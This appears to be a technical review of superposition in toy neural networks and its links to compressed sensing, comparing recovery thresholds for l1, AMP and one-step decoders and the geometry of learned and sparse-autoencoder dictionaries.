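They found that the loss is of order p when m/N is much smaller than p, and of order p²N/m, apart from logarithmic factors, when m/N is much larger than p. They also used a matrix of signs with perpendicular rows to construct weights that reach the lower bound. These weights form a fractal pattern that looks like a Persian rug. After they tuned the strength and the bias, the loss with these weights was essentially the same as that of trained networks, so the exact overlaps between individual features hardly matter.

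The two papers disagree about narrow networks. Cowsik and colleagues trained networks with up to 8,192 features and reported that the strengths became more uniform as N grew, at every width and sparsity they tested. This suggests the networks did not drop some features and keep others. Their model uses separate matrices for compressing and reading out, while Guo and colleagues use W for both. Neither paper tests whether this explains the disagreement.

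*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) studied features with unequal frequencies and controlled the amount of superposition by changing the weight decay rule used in training. Ordinary weight decay left many columns near zero, while a modified rule pulled every column towards length one. With the modified rule, the loss fell roughly as 1/m for three quite different frequency distributions, with fitted exponents between 0.89 and 1.01. With ordinary weight decay, the loss followed the total frequency of the dropped features, so its dependence on width varied with the distribution.

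Whether a network represents all its features thus depends on the training rule as well as on N, m and k. The critical width of Guo and colleagues applies to training without weight decay. Liu and colleagues also found that the loss in their networks was roughly proportional to k, whereas the later formula would give a loss closer to proportional to k². But they varied k only between 1 and about 7.5, and some features were active in a large share of inputs, so their networks were far from the limit that the formula assumes.

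Even the 1/m law is only approximate. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) reports that the final loss in a similar model, with widths from 32 to 512, falls with an exponent of 1.30 rather than 1.

Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in four families of language models. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and used the output matrix as the dictionary. The average squared overlap between tokens fell roughly as 1/m, and so did the part of the loss that depends on model size, with an exponent of 0.91. Superposition may not be the cause, because other models of scaling give the same exponent by averaging independent errors. Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that such exponents are the same for a wide range of data and architectures but that the coefficients vary. Similarly, the critical width in the toy model has a stable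 scaling but a constant that depends on the data.

### When some features are more frequent

To make the features unequal, Guo and colleagues make feature i's activation probability proportional to i^(−ε), while keeping the average number of active features the same. A larger ε raises the critical width. Narrow networks represent the most frequent features, and the features added last as width grows are so rare that omitting them increases the loss only slightly.

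The loss nevertheless falls as ε increases. Frequent features get a larger share of the hidden dimensions, so they have less crosstalk and need a weaker cut-off. Guo and colleagues derive these effects for small differences in frequency. At ε = 0.2 and N = 10,000, the most frequent feature is already about five times as common as the average one. Their calculation then predicts the direction of each change but overestimates its size.

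The transition exists only for moderate inequality, up to an ε of about 1. At ε = 2, the column lengths vary continuously from the most frequent feature to the rarest, even in narrow networks, so they no longer form two groups. Real features may well be in this range, since word frequencies in natural language follow a power law with an exponent close to 1.

The toy model's critical width also rises when the number of active features varies more from input to input, because inputs with many active features push much more noise past the cut-off and so increase the average loss from crosstalk. The same variation blurs the transition on the recovery curve but does not move its centre much.

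### A critical width for language models?

*Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) applies the same formula to distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". The paper proposes that a student of width m can carry at most m/(p log(1/p)) of the teacher's features and loses the least important ones beyond that limit. A student then needs a width of at least k log(N/k) to keep them all.

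This capacity formula comes from compressed sensing, not from a derivation for neural networks, and it only roughly approximates the recovery curve. It also fails for dense features. Because p log(1/p) is never larger than 1/e, the formula gives a capacity of at least 2.7 features per dimension however often the features are active.

The paper's first test used 48 configurations of the toy model with 10 to 40 features of unequal importance. The predicted and measured losses had a correlation of 0.93, so the formula ranks the configurations well, but its accuracy is less clear. The paper presents a "MAPE" of 93.9% as a sign of success, though MAPE normally means the average percentage error, where lower is better.

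The second test used Pythia-410M, a language model with a width of 1,024. To count its features, Sarkar and Deka trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation vector as a sparse sum of learned directions. In the middle layer they studied, they found 28,665 features, about 218 of them active at a time. For these numbers, the formula gives a critical width of 1,065, ℓ1 recovery with nonnegative entries would need about 1,216 dimensions, and the constant of 1.3 for uniform feature values would give about 1,385. By all three estimates, the teacher is slightly too narrow for its features.

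They then trained students of five widths and measured how far their predictions were from the teacher's, in nats per token.

| Student width | Features kept, by the formula | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3,446 | 1.320 |
| 256 | 6,892 | 1.008 |
| 512 | 13,784 | 0.733 |
| 768 | 20,676 | 0.652 |
| 1,024 | 27,568 | 0.586 |

The loss falls with width, as the formula predicts, but almost any account of model size would predict that too. All five students are narrower than the critical width of 1,065, so the experiment cannot show whether anything changes there. The narrower students also have fewer parameters, with 18 million at width 128 compared with 405 million at width 1,024.

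Sarkar and Deka model the losses as a constant plus a multiple of the predicted loss from dropped features. The fit is good (R² = 0.993), but it uses two fitted constants for five points. They treat the widest student's loss, 0.586, as a separate measurement of the part that does not depend on width. They also fit a smooth power law with three constants to the same data. It fits slightly better (R² = 0.998) and puts the width-independent part at only 0.13. The data therefore do not determine how much of the loss comes from missing features.

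The feature count is also uncertain, because the autoencoders used most of their 32,768 available features and a larger autoencoder might have found more. If the number of features doubled and the number active at a time stayed at 218, the critical width would rise by about 150.

Sarkar and Deka also did not check directly whether the students had lost particular features. They tested six broad properties, such as whether a text is in French or contains code, and could still read all six from the narrowest student about as well as from the teacher. They suggest that hundreds of finer features support each property, and that enough of these survive to keep it readable. Guo and colleagues cite the distillation results as consistent with their transition. A stronger test would track individual features in students both narrower and wider than the predicted width.

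## How far does the boundary depend on the decoder?

With a Gaussian matrix, the choice of decoder alone can change the required width about fortyfold. The table gives the approximate width at which each decoder begins to recover typical vectors with N = 10,000 entries, 50 of them active.

| Decoder | Active values | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | Any continuous distribution | 51 |
| AMP tuned to the distribution of values | Standard normal | 170 |
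| AMP tuned to the distribution of values | All equal to 1 | 267 |
| ℓ1 recovery, nonnegative | Any | 307 |
| ℓ1 recovery, signed | Any | 355 |
| One step, then a cut-off | All equal to 1 | 2,070 |

The first five rows require the decoder to recover the exact vector, while the last requires only the correct set of active features. The width in the last row is where the decoder finds that set half the time.

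### Decoders that need fewer measurements than ℓ1

A decoder with unlimited time could try every set of k columns until it found one that could have produced y. The k active columns span a k-dimensional subspace, and when m exceeds k, any other k columns span a different one. If the active values have a continuous distribution, y almost never lies in both subspaces, so k + 1 measurements are enough. The boundary for this decoder is therefore ρ = 1 at every δ. But with 10,000 entries, 50 of them active, there are about 10¹³⁵ sets to try.

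Even this limit assumes that the values are unknown. If every active entry equals 1, a single Gaussian measurement identifies the vector, because no two sets of columns have exactly the same sum. But the measurement would need well over a hundred correct digits to tell the sums apart.

ℓ1 recovery makes no use of the distribution of the active values. Krzakala, Mézard and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilistic Reconstruction in Compressed Sensing*, put this information into AMP. Where the standard algorithm applies a cut-off to each noisy entry, theirs computes the average value that the entry would have given its noisy estimate and the assumed distribution. This is the best possible estimate in terms of squared error.

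They studied signals in which 40% of the entries are active and have standard normal values. For these signals, ℓ1 recovery needs m/N of about 0.75, their algorithm needs about 0.59, and the unrestricted limit is 0.4. In the (δ, ρ) plane, the boundary is at (0.75, 0.53) for ℓ1 and (0.59, 0.68) for their algorithm, while the limit is at (0.4, 1).

Between 0.4 and 0.59, the measurements determine the vector but the algorithm cannot find it. Krzakala and colleagues calculate how the probability of candidate solutions depends on their distance from the true vector. Whenever m exceeds k, the probability is highest at distance zero, but below 0.59 it has a second, lower peak farther away. The algorithm starts far from the true vector and moves toward higher probability, so it stops at the lower peak. In simulations with 15,000 entries, Gaussian matrices and matrices of random signs both behaved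 as this calculation predicts.

Unlike the ℓ1 threshold, this algorithm's threshold depends on the active values. For the example in the table, state evolution gives about 170 dimensions if the values are normally distributed, but 267 if they all equal 1. With normal values, the algorithm can detect the largest entries early and remove their interference, which exposes smaller ones. It can't do this when all the values are equal, because no active entry is larger than the others.

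For very sparse vectors, Donoho and colleagues show that no entrywise function in AMP does noticeably better than a simple cut-off if it has to work for every distribution of values. The advantage therefore comes from knowing the distribution. Guessing the distribution wrong usually does little harm, but Krzakala and colleagues found a narrow region where ℓ1 did better than an algorithm that assumed normally distributed values when the true values were +1 and −1.

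### Matrices designed for the decoder

A designed matrix can remove the remaining gap. Krzakala and colleagues divide the vector into blocks and measure the first block at a higher rate than the rest, so the algorithm recovers it easily. Other measurements combine neighbouring blocks, so recovering one block reduces the interference in the next, and the solution spreads through the vector block by block.

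One test used a vector of 40,000 entries, 40% of them active, divided into 15 blocks. The matrix took 0.7 measurements per entry in the first block and 0.485 in each of the others, or about 0.5 overall. The algorithm recovered the vector, although it would have failed with an ordinary Gaussian matrix and the same number of measurements. With more blocks, the required number of measurements approaches the limit of one per active entry.

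The same matrices do not help ℓ1 recovery, even when both decoders receive the same y. A seed works only if the correct solution is already favoured and the algorithm is stuck elsewhere. ℓ1 recovery reaches the minimum of its objective, but below the threshold that minimum is the wrong vector.

Measurement noise weakens these distinctions. When the active values are normally distributed with variance 1 and the matrix entries have variance 1/N, the sharp transition in the tuned algorithm disappears once the noise variance exceeds about 0.0008. Above that level, the error rises smoothly as the number of measurements falls.

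### Thresholding without the correction

In *Optimally Tuned Iterative Reconstruction Algorithms for Compressed Sensing*, Maleki and Donoho (2009) tested how well simpler algorithms, without AMP's correction term, could do with the best possible settings. They ran more than 90 million reconstructions. For each algorithm and setting, they used 100 random problems with N = 800 at each of 900 grid points in the (δ, ρ) plane. They counted a reconstruction as successful if its error was at most 1% of the length of the true vector.

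The algorithms included soft thresholding, which AMP also uses, and hard thresholding, which leaves large entries unchanged. A third family used thresholding only to choose candidate positions, then found the best values at those positions by least squares. Each algorithm had a sharp transition. But Donoho and colleagues report that even with the best cut-offs, the transition for iterative thresholding came at significantly smaller ρ than for ℓ1. AMP's correction adds almost no computation per iteration, so the lower boundary is not simply a result of using a faster algorithm.

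The transitions of the simpler algorithms are also less universal. Maleki and Donoho found that these transitions depended on the sizes of the active entries, and that entries of equal size with random signs were generally the hardest case. Several kinds of random matrix gave the same transition. Matrices made from random rows of an orthogonal matrix sometimes gave a different one and needed other settings, although they followed the Gaussian curve in the ℓ1 experiments.

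### A single step

The toy model decodes in one step, so it cannot use a first estimate to reduce the interference in a later one. Suppose the columns aᵢ are Gaussian with average squared length 1, k random entries of x equal 1, and the rest are zero. The decoder reports feature i as active if aᵢ·y exceeds a cut-off.

*Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact joint distribution of these numbers. Apart from small corrections, they are independent normal variables with variance k/m and a mean of 1 for active features and 0 for inactive ones. A cut-off separates the two groups only if the largest inactive number is below the smallest active one.

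The largest of N − k standard normal variables is about √(2 log(N − k)), and the smallest of k is about −√(2 log k). Multiplying both by √(k/m) and requiring a gap between the groups gives

m ≈ k(√(2 log k) + √(2 log(N − k)))².

Li and colleagues prove that this threshold is sharp when k and N/k both tend to infinity. The decoder finds the whole set with probability tending to 1 at any fixed percentage above the threshold, and every common cut-off fails at any fixed percentage below it. They also simulated recovery with k = 1,024 and N = k⁴, or about 10¹² features, by drawing only the extreme values instead of the whole matrix. The decoder found the right set in 4,056 of 4,096 trials at 28% above the predicted width.

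For N = 10,000 and k = 50, the formula gives about 2,510 dimensions, but it overstates the extremes of such small groups. The level that one in 9,950 standard normal variables exceeds on average is 3.72, not the 4.29 the formula uses, and the level for one in 50 is 2.05, not 2.80. The corrected levels reduce the width to about 1,670, where the chance of finding the whole set is only about 15%. That chance reaches 50% at about 2,070 dimensions, 90% at 2,790 and 99% at 3,700. For nonnegative ℓ1 recovery, by contrast, the whole transition takes place within a few dozen dimensions of 307.

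The best cut-off in this example is about 0.61. It is above the midpoint between 0 and 1 because inactive features far outnumber active ones, so their largest value is more extreme. A cut-off of 0.5 would raise the first-order width from 2,510 to about 3,680.

### How much one step costs

Li and colleagues compare their threshold with the ℓ1 results of Donoho and Tanner. If log k is negligible compared with log N, both methods need about 2k log N dimensions, so to first order the one-step decoder is as good as ℓ1 recovery. If log k is nearly as large as log N, one step needs about 8k log k dimensions, while ℓ1 needs a vanishing fraction of that.

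In the example, log k is about 42% of log N, which is between these extremes. One-step recovery needs about seven times as many dimensions as nonnegative ℓ1 recovery. The two dimension counts become comparable only at extreme sparsity. Even with 50 active features out of 10³⁰, log k would still be 6% of log N, and the first-order one-step width would be about 1.5 times 2k log N.

Part of the difference comes from the term √(2 log k), which accounts for the active feature most affected by interference. The rest arises because the decoder cannot subtract the interference caused by features it has already found.

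### No one-step curve in the plane

Unlike the ℓ1 boundary, the one-step boundary does not tend to a fixed positive ρ when k, m and N grow in proportion. At a fixed ρ, the interference has variance ρ at every size, so each inactive feature has the same positive chance of exceeding the cut-off. The expected number of errors therefore grows with N, and the chance of no errors tends to zero. Li and colleagues assume in their threshold theorem that N/k tends to infinity, but the exact distribution behind the theorem does not require this, so the argument also applies in the proportional limit.

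At four features per dimension, the next table compares the nonnegative ℓ1 threshold with the number of active features at which the one-step decoder finds the whole set half the time.

| N | m | Active features, ℓ1 | Active features, one step | ρ, one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 910 | 59 | 0.024 |
| 1 million | 250,000 | 91,000 | 3,300 | 0.013 |
| 100 million | 25 million | 9.1 million | 230,000 | 0.009 |

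The ℓ1 threshold stays at ρ = 0.365, while the one-step threshold falls roughly as 1/(8 log N) for large N. In the limit, exact one-step recovery fails wherever ρ is positive. So if a toy model's boundary lies on or close to the recovery curve, the reason cannot be that the model's own decoder starts to recover the exact set there.

### A guarantee for a fixed dictionary

Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove a one-step theorem for a fixed W and random inputs. Each feature is active independently with probability p = k/N and has the value 1 when active. If the columns have length 1, they set the bias for feature i to

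bᵢ = −½ − p Σⱼ≠ᵢ wᵢ·wⱼ.

The second term cancels the average interference. Before the ReLU, the network then has

(xᵢ − ½) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ)(xⱼ − p).

The first part is ½ for an active feature and −½ for an inactive one, so the decoder is right whenever the sum is smaller than ½ in absolute value. The terms of the sum are independent and have mean zero, and none exceeds the largest overlap μ between two columns. If the rows of W are perpendicular and equally long, the terms' variances add up to at most k/m.

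Bernstein's inequality bounds the probability that such a sum is large. Here it gives a failure probability of at most

2 exp(−(1/8)/(k/m + μ/6))

for each feature. Adding this over all N features shows that the whole set is correct with probability at least 1 − η if

k/m ≤ 1/(8 log(2N/η)) − μ/6.

When μ is small compared with 1/log N, the decoder can therefore handle a number of active features of order m/log N.

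The theorem's constants are conservative. For N = 10,000, k = 50 and η = 0.01, the condition requires about 6,700 dimensions even if the columns overlap as little as possible. A Gaussian matrix with 10,000 columns never meets the condition while m is below N, because its largest overlap is at least about 0.056 and the condition requires less than 0.052. Yet the exact distribution shows that 3,700 dimensions are enough for a typical Gaussian matrix. The theorem is useful because it applies to a given dictionary, but it does not locate the boundary.

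The same paper bounds the error in the output values. The leading term of the width needed to keep every output within a small tolerance t of the correct 0 or 1 grows as 1/t². An accuracy of 0.1 takes about a hundred times as many dimensions as finding the right set. More precise values need more dimensions because the interference never vanishes and the decoder has no second step to remove it.

### When the decoder must work for every set

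The results so far are for random sets of active features. If someone who knows the dictionary chooses the set, they can pick features whose overlaps with one particular feature all have the same sign. The interference then adds up to order k/√m instead of √(k/m), so the width m must be of order k² to keep it small.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an exact test for binary inputs. For each column, the test sums the k largest positive overlaps and the absolute values of the k − 1 most negative ones. Some choice of biases works for every set of up to k features exactly when each column's total is less than the column's squared length. This can be checked by sorting the overlaps, whereas the corresponding condition for ℓ1 recovery is hard to check for a given matrix.

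If all pairs of columns have equally large overlaps and N is greater than m + 1, the test allows k to be half of

√(m(N − 1)/(N − m)),

up to rounding. With 10,000 features, a guarantee for all sets of 50 would require about 4,950 dimensions, if such a dictionary exists at that size. A Gaussian dictionary has some overlaps that are much larger than average. By a direct estimate, the relevant totals would be less than 1 only above about 80,000 dimensions, far more than the number of features.

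Other linear readouts also need a width that grows almost quadratically with k. Vompa (2026) recounts in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* that Garg, Kleinberg and Peng considered linear maps that must reproduce every k-sparse vector with entries between −1 and 1, to within a fixed error in each entry. They proved that a width of order k² log N is sufficient, and that every linear decoder needs at least order (k²/log k) log(N/k). The unspecified constants matter at practical sizes. In the running example, k² log N is about 23,000, although 10,000 dimensions would be enough for 10,000 features.

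Vompa proves that the same kind of linear readout needs only order k log N dimensions, not k², when the set of active features is fixed and the directions are random. With an allowed error of ½ and a failure probability of 1%, the bound is 8k log(200N), or about 5,800 dimensions in the example. The difference between k² and k comes from requiring one dictionary and readout to work for every set at once. ℓ1 recovery can meet that requirement with a width proportional to k, apart from a logarithmic factor, so using a linear readout instead increases the required width much more for worst-case sets than for typical ones.

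### What counts as success

A decoder can classify nearly every feature correctly and still miss most of the active ones. The table shows this for N = 10,000 and k = 50, with active values of 1. At each width, the one-step decoder uses the cut-off that minimises the expected number of errors.

| Width | Active features found, of 50 | False positives | Chance that the whole set is right |
|---|---|---|---|
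| 307 | 9 | 3.7 | Almost zero |
| 530 | 25 | 5.7 | Almost zero |
| 1,000 | 43 | 3.1 | 1 in 30,000 |
| 1,670 | 48.8 | 0.7 | 15% |
| 2,070 | 49.6 | 0.3 | 50% |
| 2,510 | 49.9 | 0.1 | 80% |

At 307 dimensions, which is the threshold for ℓ1 recovery, the decoder classifies 99.6% of features correctly but finds only nine of the 50 active ones. Reporting every feature as inactive would be correct for 99.5% of them.

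Li and colleagues show that for a fixed cut-off, the share of wrong features tends to zero exactly when m/k tends to infinity, with no logarithm in the condition. For sparse features this is a weak standard, since a decoder that never reports anything also meets it. A better measure is the number of errors relative to k. With a cut-off just below 1, the number of false positives is at most about N exp(−m/2k), which falls below k when

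m > 2k log(N/k),

or 530 dimensions in the example. Requiring errors to be few compared with k thus gives log(N/k), the logarithm that appears in the scaling of trained toy models. Requiring no errors at all replaces it with the logarithms of N − k and k separately.

The toy model's loss is yet another measure, the average squared error. For a fixed Gaussian dictionary, the best one-step estimate of each entry has an error that changes smoothly with m and p, including at 307 dimensions, where it is still about 77% of the error of an output that ignores the input. This high error helps explain how a trained network can start to represent every feature at a width of about 340 and still reproduce them poorly. The error of a fixed readout has no jump, but the trained network has a transition because training can change W and drop features.

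How sharp the ℓ1 boundary looks also depends on the criterion. The probability of exact recovery falls abruptly from one to zero, but Krzakala and colleagues note that the average squared error rises continuously from zero. Just below the required number of measurements, ℓ1 recovery returns a vector that is wrong but close to the true one. The error of their own algorithm instead jumps to a positive value when the algorithm stops at the wrong peak.

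### Weak features and further computation

The one-step widths above assume that every active feature equals 1. Among 50 values drawn uniformly from [0, 1], as in the toy model, the smallest is typically about 0.02. A one-step decoder would need hundreds of thousands of dimensions to distinguish it from interference, so with 10,000 features it is unlikely to find the exact set at any width below N. The threshold for ℓ1 recovery remains 307. Average squared error is also largely unaffected, because missing an entry of 0.02 adds only 0.0004 to the squared error.

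A network may also need to compute something from the features, not just list them. Li and colleagues analyse a layer with one output for every pair of features, which should be active only when both features are. With the best common bias, the width must be about

k(3√(2 log k) + √(2 log(N − k)))²,

or 8,000 dimensions to first order in the example, compared with 2,510 for finding the features. The cut-off now has to separate the sum of the two smallest active numbers from the sum of the largest active and the largest inactive one. Finding the features first and combining them in a later layer needs less width, because the intermediate cut-off removes the interference.

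Other information carried by the same layer also adds interference. Li and colleagues show that independent Gaussian content multiplies all the one-step widths by the ratio of the total squared activity to that of the features the layer reads. If those features account for only a quarter of the total, the widths quadruple.

The one-step limits also apply to the usual tools for finding features. Vompa points out that a standard sparse autoencoder's encoder uses one linear map and an activation function, and proposes an encoder that refines its estimate over several steps. The best iterative method depended on how much the active values differed in size. In language models, where a few values were much larger than the rest, subtracting the strongest features one at a time worked best. The methods differed less in vision models, where the values were more even.

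Vompa also cites a proof that transformers can carry out iterative sparse recovery across their layers. The rest of the network may therefore still be able to use a feature that one linear readout cannot separate from interference.

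## Do learned feature directions behave like a random matrix?

In small toy models, training arranges the feature directions in small groups, each in its own subspace, so they do not behave like a random matrix. With these directions as the dictionary, ℓ1 recovery of the whole vector fails at far fewer active features than with a large Gaussian matrix of the same shape. Larger trained dictionaries look more random, but the statistics researchers have measured are not enough to determine their recovery threshold.

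### Learned shapes as projected simplices

Elhage and colleagues treat the columns of W as the corners of a polytope. They note that one can construct such a shape by taking the N unit vectors and projecting out the directions W does not represent. For example, projecting three unit vectors along (1, 1, 1) gives an equilateral triangle. The same projection determines whether ℓ1 recovery works, so we can test a learned shape by counting the faces that remain after projection.

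Donoho and Tanner state their face-counting formula for columns in general position. Pairs of opposite columns violate this condition in three or more dimensions, because any two pairs lie in a common plane. The safe rule is to count a set of features as recoverable if its columns are linearly independent and some linear function equals 1 on all of them and is less than 1 on every other column. The table applies this rule to the shapes that Elhage and colleagues found, with nonnegative entries.

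| Shape | Features | Dimensions | One active | Two active | Three active | Four active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | – | – |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 1 | – |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 1 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 8 of 8 | 16 of 28 | 8 of 56 | 0 of 70 |

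A square antiprism has two parallel squares, one rotated 45 degrees from the other. The diagonals of the squares are not edges, so recovery fails on them too.

In the first three shapes, W represents every direction except (1, 1, …, 1). Elhage and colleagues argue that this is the best direction to leave out when the features are sparse and equally important. Leaving it out is also ideal for nonnegative ℓ1 recovery, which then fails only if every feature in the shape is active, as in the earlier example with three colours.

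The pentagon fails earlier. If two features that are not neighbours both equal 1, their directions add up to 0.618 times the direction of the feature between them. ℓ1 recovery picks the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values, so it returns that single feature with value 0.618 instead of the true pair, whose values sum to 2.

### Dictionaries made of blocks

Larger toy models combine several of these shapes in perpendicular subspaces, an arrangement that geometers call a tegum product. Recovery of the whole vector succeeds if and only if it succeeds in every block, as with the MRI scans that Monajemi and Donoho studied.

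To count the recoverable sets, write a polynomial for each block in which the coefficient of tʲ is the number of recoverable sets of j features, and multiply the polynomials. A triangle and an opposite pair give

(1 + 3t + 3t²)(1 + 2t) = 1 + 5t + 9t² + 6t³.

The combined shape is a triangular bipyramid, which is two pyramids joined at their base. It has 5 vertices, 9 edges and 6 triangular faces. Every pair of vertices is joined by an edge except the two tips.

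For m opposite pairs the product is (1 + 2t)ᵐ, so the success rate with k random active features is

2ᵏ (m choose k) / (2m choose k) ≈ exp(−k²/4m).

At the plateau, the network with 30 dimensions represents 60 of its 400 features as 30 pairs. The recovery success rate is 0.76 with 6 active features, 0.41 with 10 and 0.04 with 17. For a 30×60 Gaussian matrix, the threshold is near 17 active features, according to the recovery curve.

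The same reasoning gives the growth rate for other blocks. If s is the size of the smallest set that a block cannot recover, each such set is fully active with probability about (k/N)ˢ, and the number of such sets is proportional to m. The expected number of failures is therefore of order m(k/m)ˢ, which reaches 1 when k is of order m^(1−1/s). The exponent of m is 1/2 for pairs and pentagons, 2/3 for triangles and 3/4 for tetrahedra.

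The next table gives the approximate number of active features at which recovery of the whole vector succeeds half the time. The Gaussian columns give the threshold from the recovery curve for the same N and m.

| Blocks | m = 30 | Gaussian, m = 30 | m = 3,000 | Gaussian, m = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pairs | 9 | 17 | 91 | 1,675 |
| Pentagons | 7 | 14 | 72 | 1,440 |
| Triangles | 16 | 21 | 350 | 2,080 |
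| Tetrahedra | 20 | 23 | 650 | 2,300 |

Tetrahedra come close to the Gaussian threshold in 30 dimensions but fall far below it in 3,000. No fixed positive ρ is a threshold for any of these dictionaries. For example, the success rate for opposite pairs at ρ = 0.3 is about one half at m = 30 and below 10⁻³⁴ at m = 3,000. For a Gaussian matrix at the same point, the success rate tends to 1 as m grows.

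The transition for opposite pairs never becomes sharp, unlike the Gaussian one. At every size, the number of active features at 10% success is about 4.7 times the number at 90%. At m = 3,000, the success rate falls from 90% at about 36 active features to 10% at about 166.

The cause is the fixed size of the blocks, not their regular shape. A single regular simplex with m + 1 features in m dimensions is as regular as a triangle, but it allows recovery of every set of active features except the full set.

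### What a failed block loses

When both members of an opposite pair are active, with values a and b, the hidden layer contains only the difference a − b. A single active feature of that size would give the same hidden vector, so no decoder can tell the two inputs apart, however much computation it uses. More computation does help with a Gaussian dictionary.

For this dictionary of perpendicular opposite pairs, the toy model's one-step decoder is as good as ℓ1 recovery. The two decoders agree on every input when the columns have length one and the biases are zero. With Gaussian directions, there is a large gap between them.

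Whether recovery succeeds still depends on how success is measured. Shi and colleagues analyse a pair whose active values are all 1. The decoder explains a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is at least 95% whenever p is at most 0.048, regardless of the number of pairs. But the chance that the decoder gets the whole vector right falls as the number of pairs grows. At p = 0.048, it is about 93% with 30 pairs and about 0.1% with 3,000.

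### Do larger toy models still form blocks?

Elhage and colleagues suspected that the neat shapes were partly a peculiarity of their toy model. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues looked for similar order in larger networks in *Spectral Superposition* (2026). They trained 3,200 toy models with 1,024 equally important features, using 32 widths from 16 to 512 and 50 levels of sparsity. In every model, the features' capacities added up to nearly m, the largest possible total.

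They prove that if the total is exactly m, each feature lies in a single eigenspace of WWᵀ, a subspace in which the matrix multiplies every vector by the same number. Features in different eigenspaces are perpendicular, and those in the same eigenspace form a tight frame, meaning that together they cover all its directions equally. The shapes in small toy models all fit this description.

But the result does not imply small blocks. For thirty perpendicular opposite pairs, WWᵀ is twice the identity matrix, so all 60 features share one eigenspace. A large tight frame with no visible block structure would also have a single eigenspace. Distinguishing the two cases requires looking at the overlaps between individual features.

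High total capacity is also weak evidence of order when features greatly outnumber dimensions. The capacities of equal-length features with random directions add up to about m/(1 + δ). With 1,024 features, this is 98% of the maximum at a width of 16 but only 67% at a width of 512. The trained networks are therefore clearly more ordered than random directions at width 512, but not necessarily at width 16. Ivanov and colleagues also found that very sparse features spread over more eigenspaces, with a slight loss of capacity.

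Cowsik and colleagues give more direct evidence against small blocks. They examined the product of their networks' readout and compression matrices, which corresponds to WᵀW. In a network with 512 features and p = 0.045, the diagonal entries were all about 1.29, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The off-diagonal entries looked like noise with a mean near zero.

For each feature, they also checked whether a few large overlaps dominate the interference, using the ratio

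Σ |overlap|³ / (Σ overlap²)^(3/2),

where both sums run over the other features. The ratio is 1 for opposite pairs, 0.71 for triangles and 0.58 for tetrahedra, however many blocks there are. For Gaussian overlaps it is about 1.6/√N, or 0.02 at N = 8,192. In the trained networks, the largest ratio over all features moved towards zero as N grew, so these networks cannot consist of small separate blocks.

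The ratio is less sensitive to an isolated opposite pair. With 20 features per dimension, one exactly opposite partner would add only about 0.01 to it. Such a pair would also barely change the loss, which in these large networks depends on the overlaps only through their total size. The whole-vector success rate of ℓ1 recovery is much more sensitive, because a few bad sets of columns can lower it substantially.

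Other studies also suggest that large trained dictionaries are close to random but slightly better arranged. When the networks of Guo and colleagues represent every feature, the crosstalk approximation predicts a slightly higher loss than they measured. They attribute the difference to finite size and note that treating the crosstalk as Gaussian overstates how much noise gets past the ReLU. Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that the learned matrices in several studies resemble equiangular tight frames, in which all pairs of columns overlap equally in absolute value. In experiments with fixed matrices, large frames designed to have small, even overlaps followed the Gaussian curve, so this resemblance would make learned matrices more likely to follow it too. This reasoning applies only to large frames, since small arrangements such as triangles and tetrahedra are also equiangular tight frames.

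### Dictionaries from trained language models

Sparse autoencoders estimate the dictionaries in language models. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, measured 40 published matrices, 24 from sparse autoencoders and 16 from the weights of a language model. The matrices had between 4.5 and 85 columns per dimension. Borobia and colleagues scaled each column to length one and then calculated its leverage, which is the corresponding diagonal entry of P, the projection onto the row space. For a matrix to follow the recovery curve, its leverages should all be close to δ.

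They summarise the leverages by dividing the average squared interference of the best linear readout by the smallest value possible for any dictionary of the same size. This ratio is 1 if and only if every leverage equals δ. It ranged from 1.0055 to 1.2018 for the published matrices, compared with 1.0000 to 1.0005 for Gaussian matrices of matching sizes.

The leverages varied much more than you would expect from these ratios. Their standard deviation was between 9% and 47% of the mean, compared with at most 2% for the Gaussian matrices. Near 47%, the columns are clearly not equally visible, so the ℓ1 success rate may depend on which features are active as well as on how many.

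A control experiment suggests that the unevenness comes from what the language model has learned. Researchers had published autoencoders, made with the same procedure, for both the trained SmolLM2-135M model and a randomly initialised copy. Across ten layers, the ratio for the random copy was between 1.0038 and 1.0065, and in each layer it was lower than for the trained model. This comparison covers only one language model. Autoencoder features that are never active can also distort the leverages, because their columns still count.

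Even a ratio of 1 would not show that a dictionary behaves like a Gaussian matrix. In an example from Borobia and colleagues, several copies of the same orthogonal basis are placed side by side. Every leverage equals δ, but no decoder can distinguish the identical columns. Mutually perpendicular opposite pairs, triangles and tetrahedra also have a ratio of 1. The ratio measures how uniform the diagonal of P is, not whether a few large entries dominate off the diagonal.

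### Does training improve on random directions?

Borobia and colleagues also trained 400 small networks to recover sparse binary inputs from a narrower layer. Some minimised the average squared error and others the average fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily. For each feature, they solved a linear programme to find the number of active features at which a linear readout with a cut-off can no longer detect that feature in every possible input. The table gives this limit for the worst feature in networks with two features per dimension.

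| Width | Squared error | Fourth power | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.00 | 4.49 | 3.16 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 6.02 | 4.43 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 8.04 | 6.24 |
| 400 | 1.07 | 10.51 | 8.91 |

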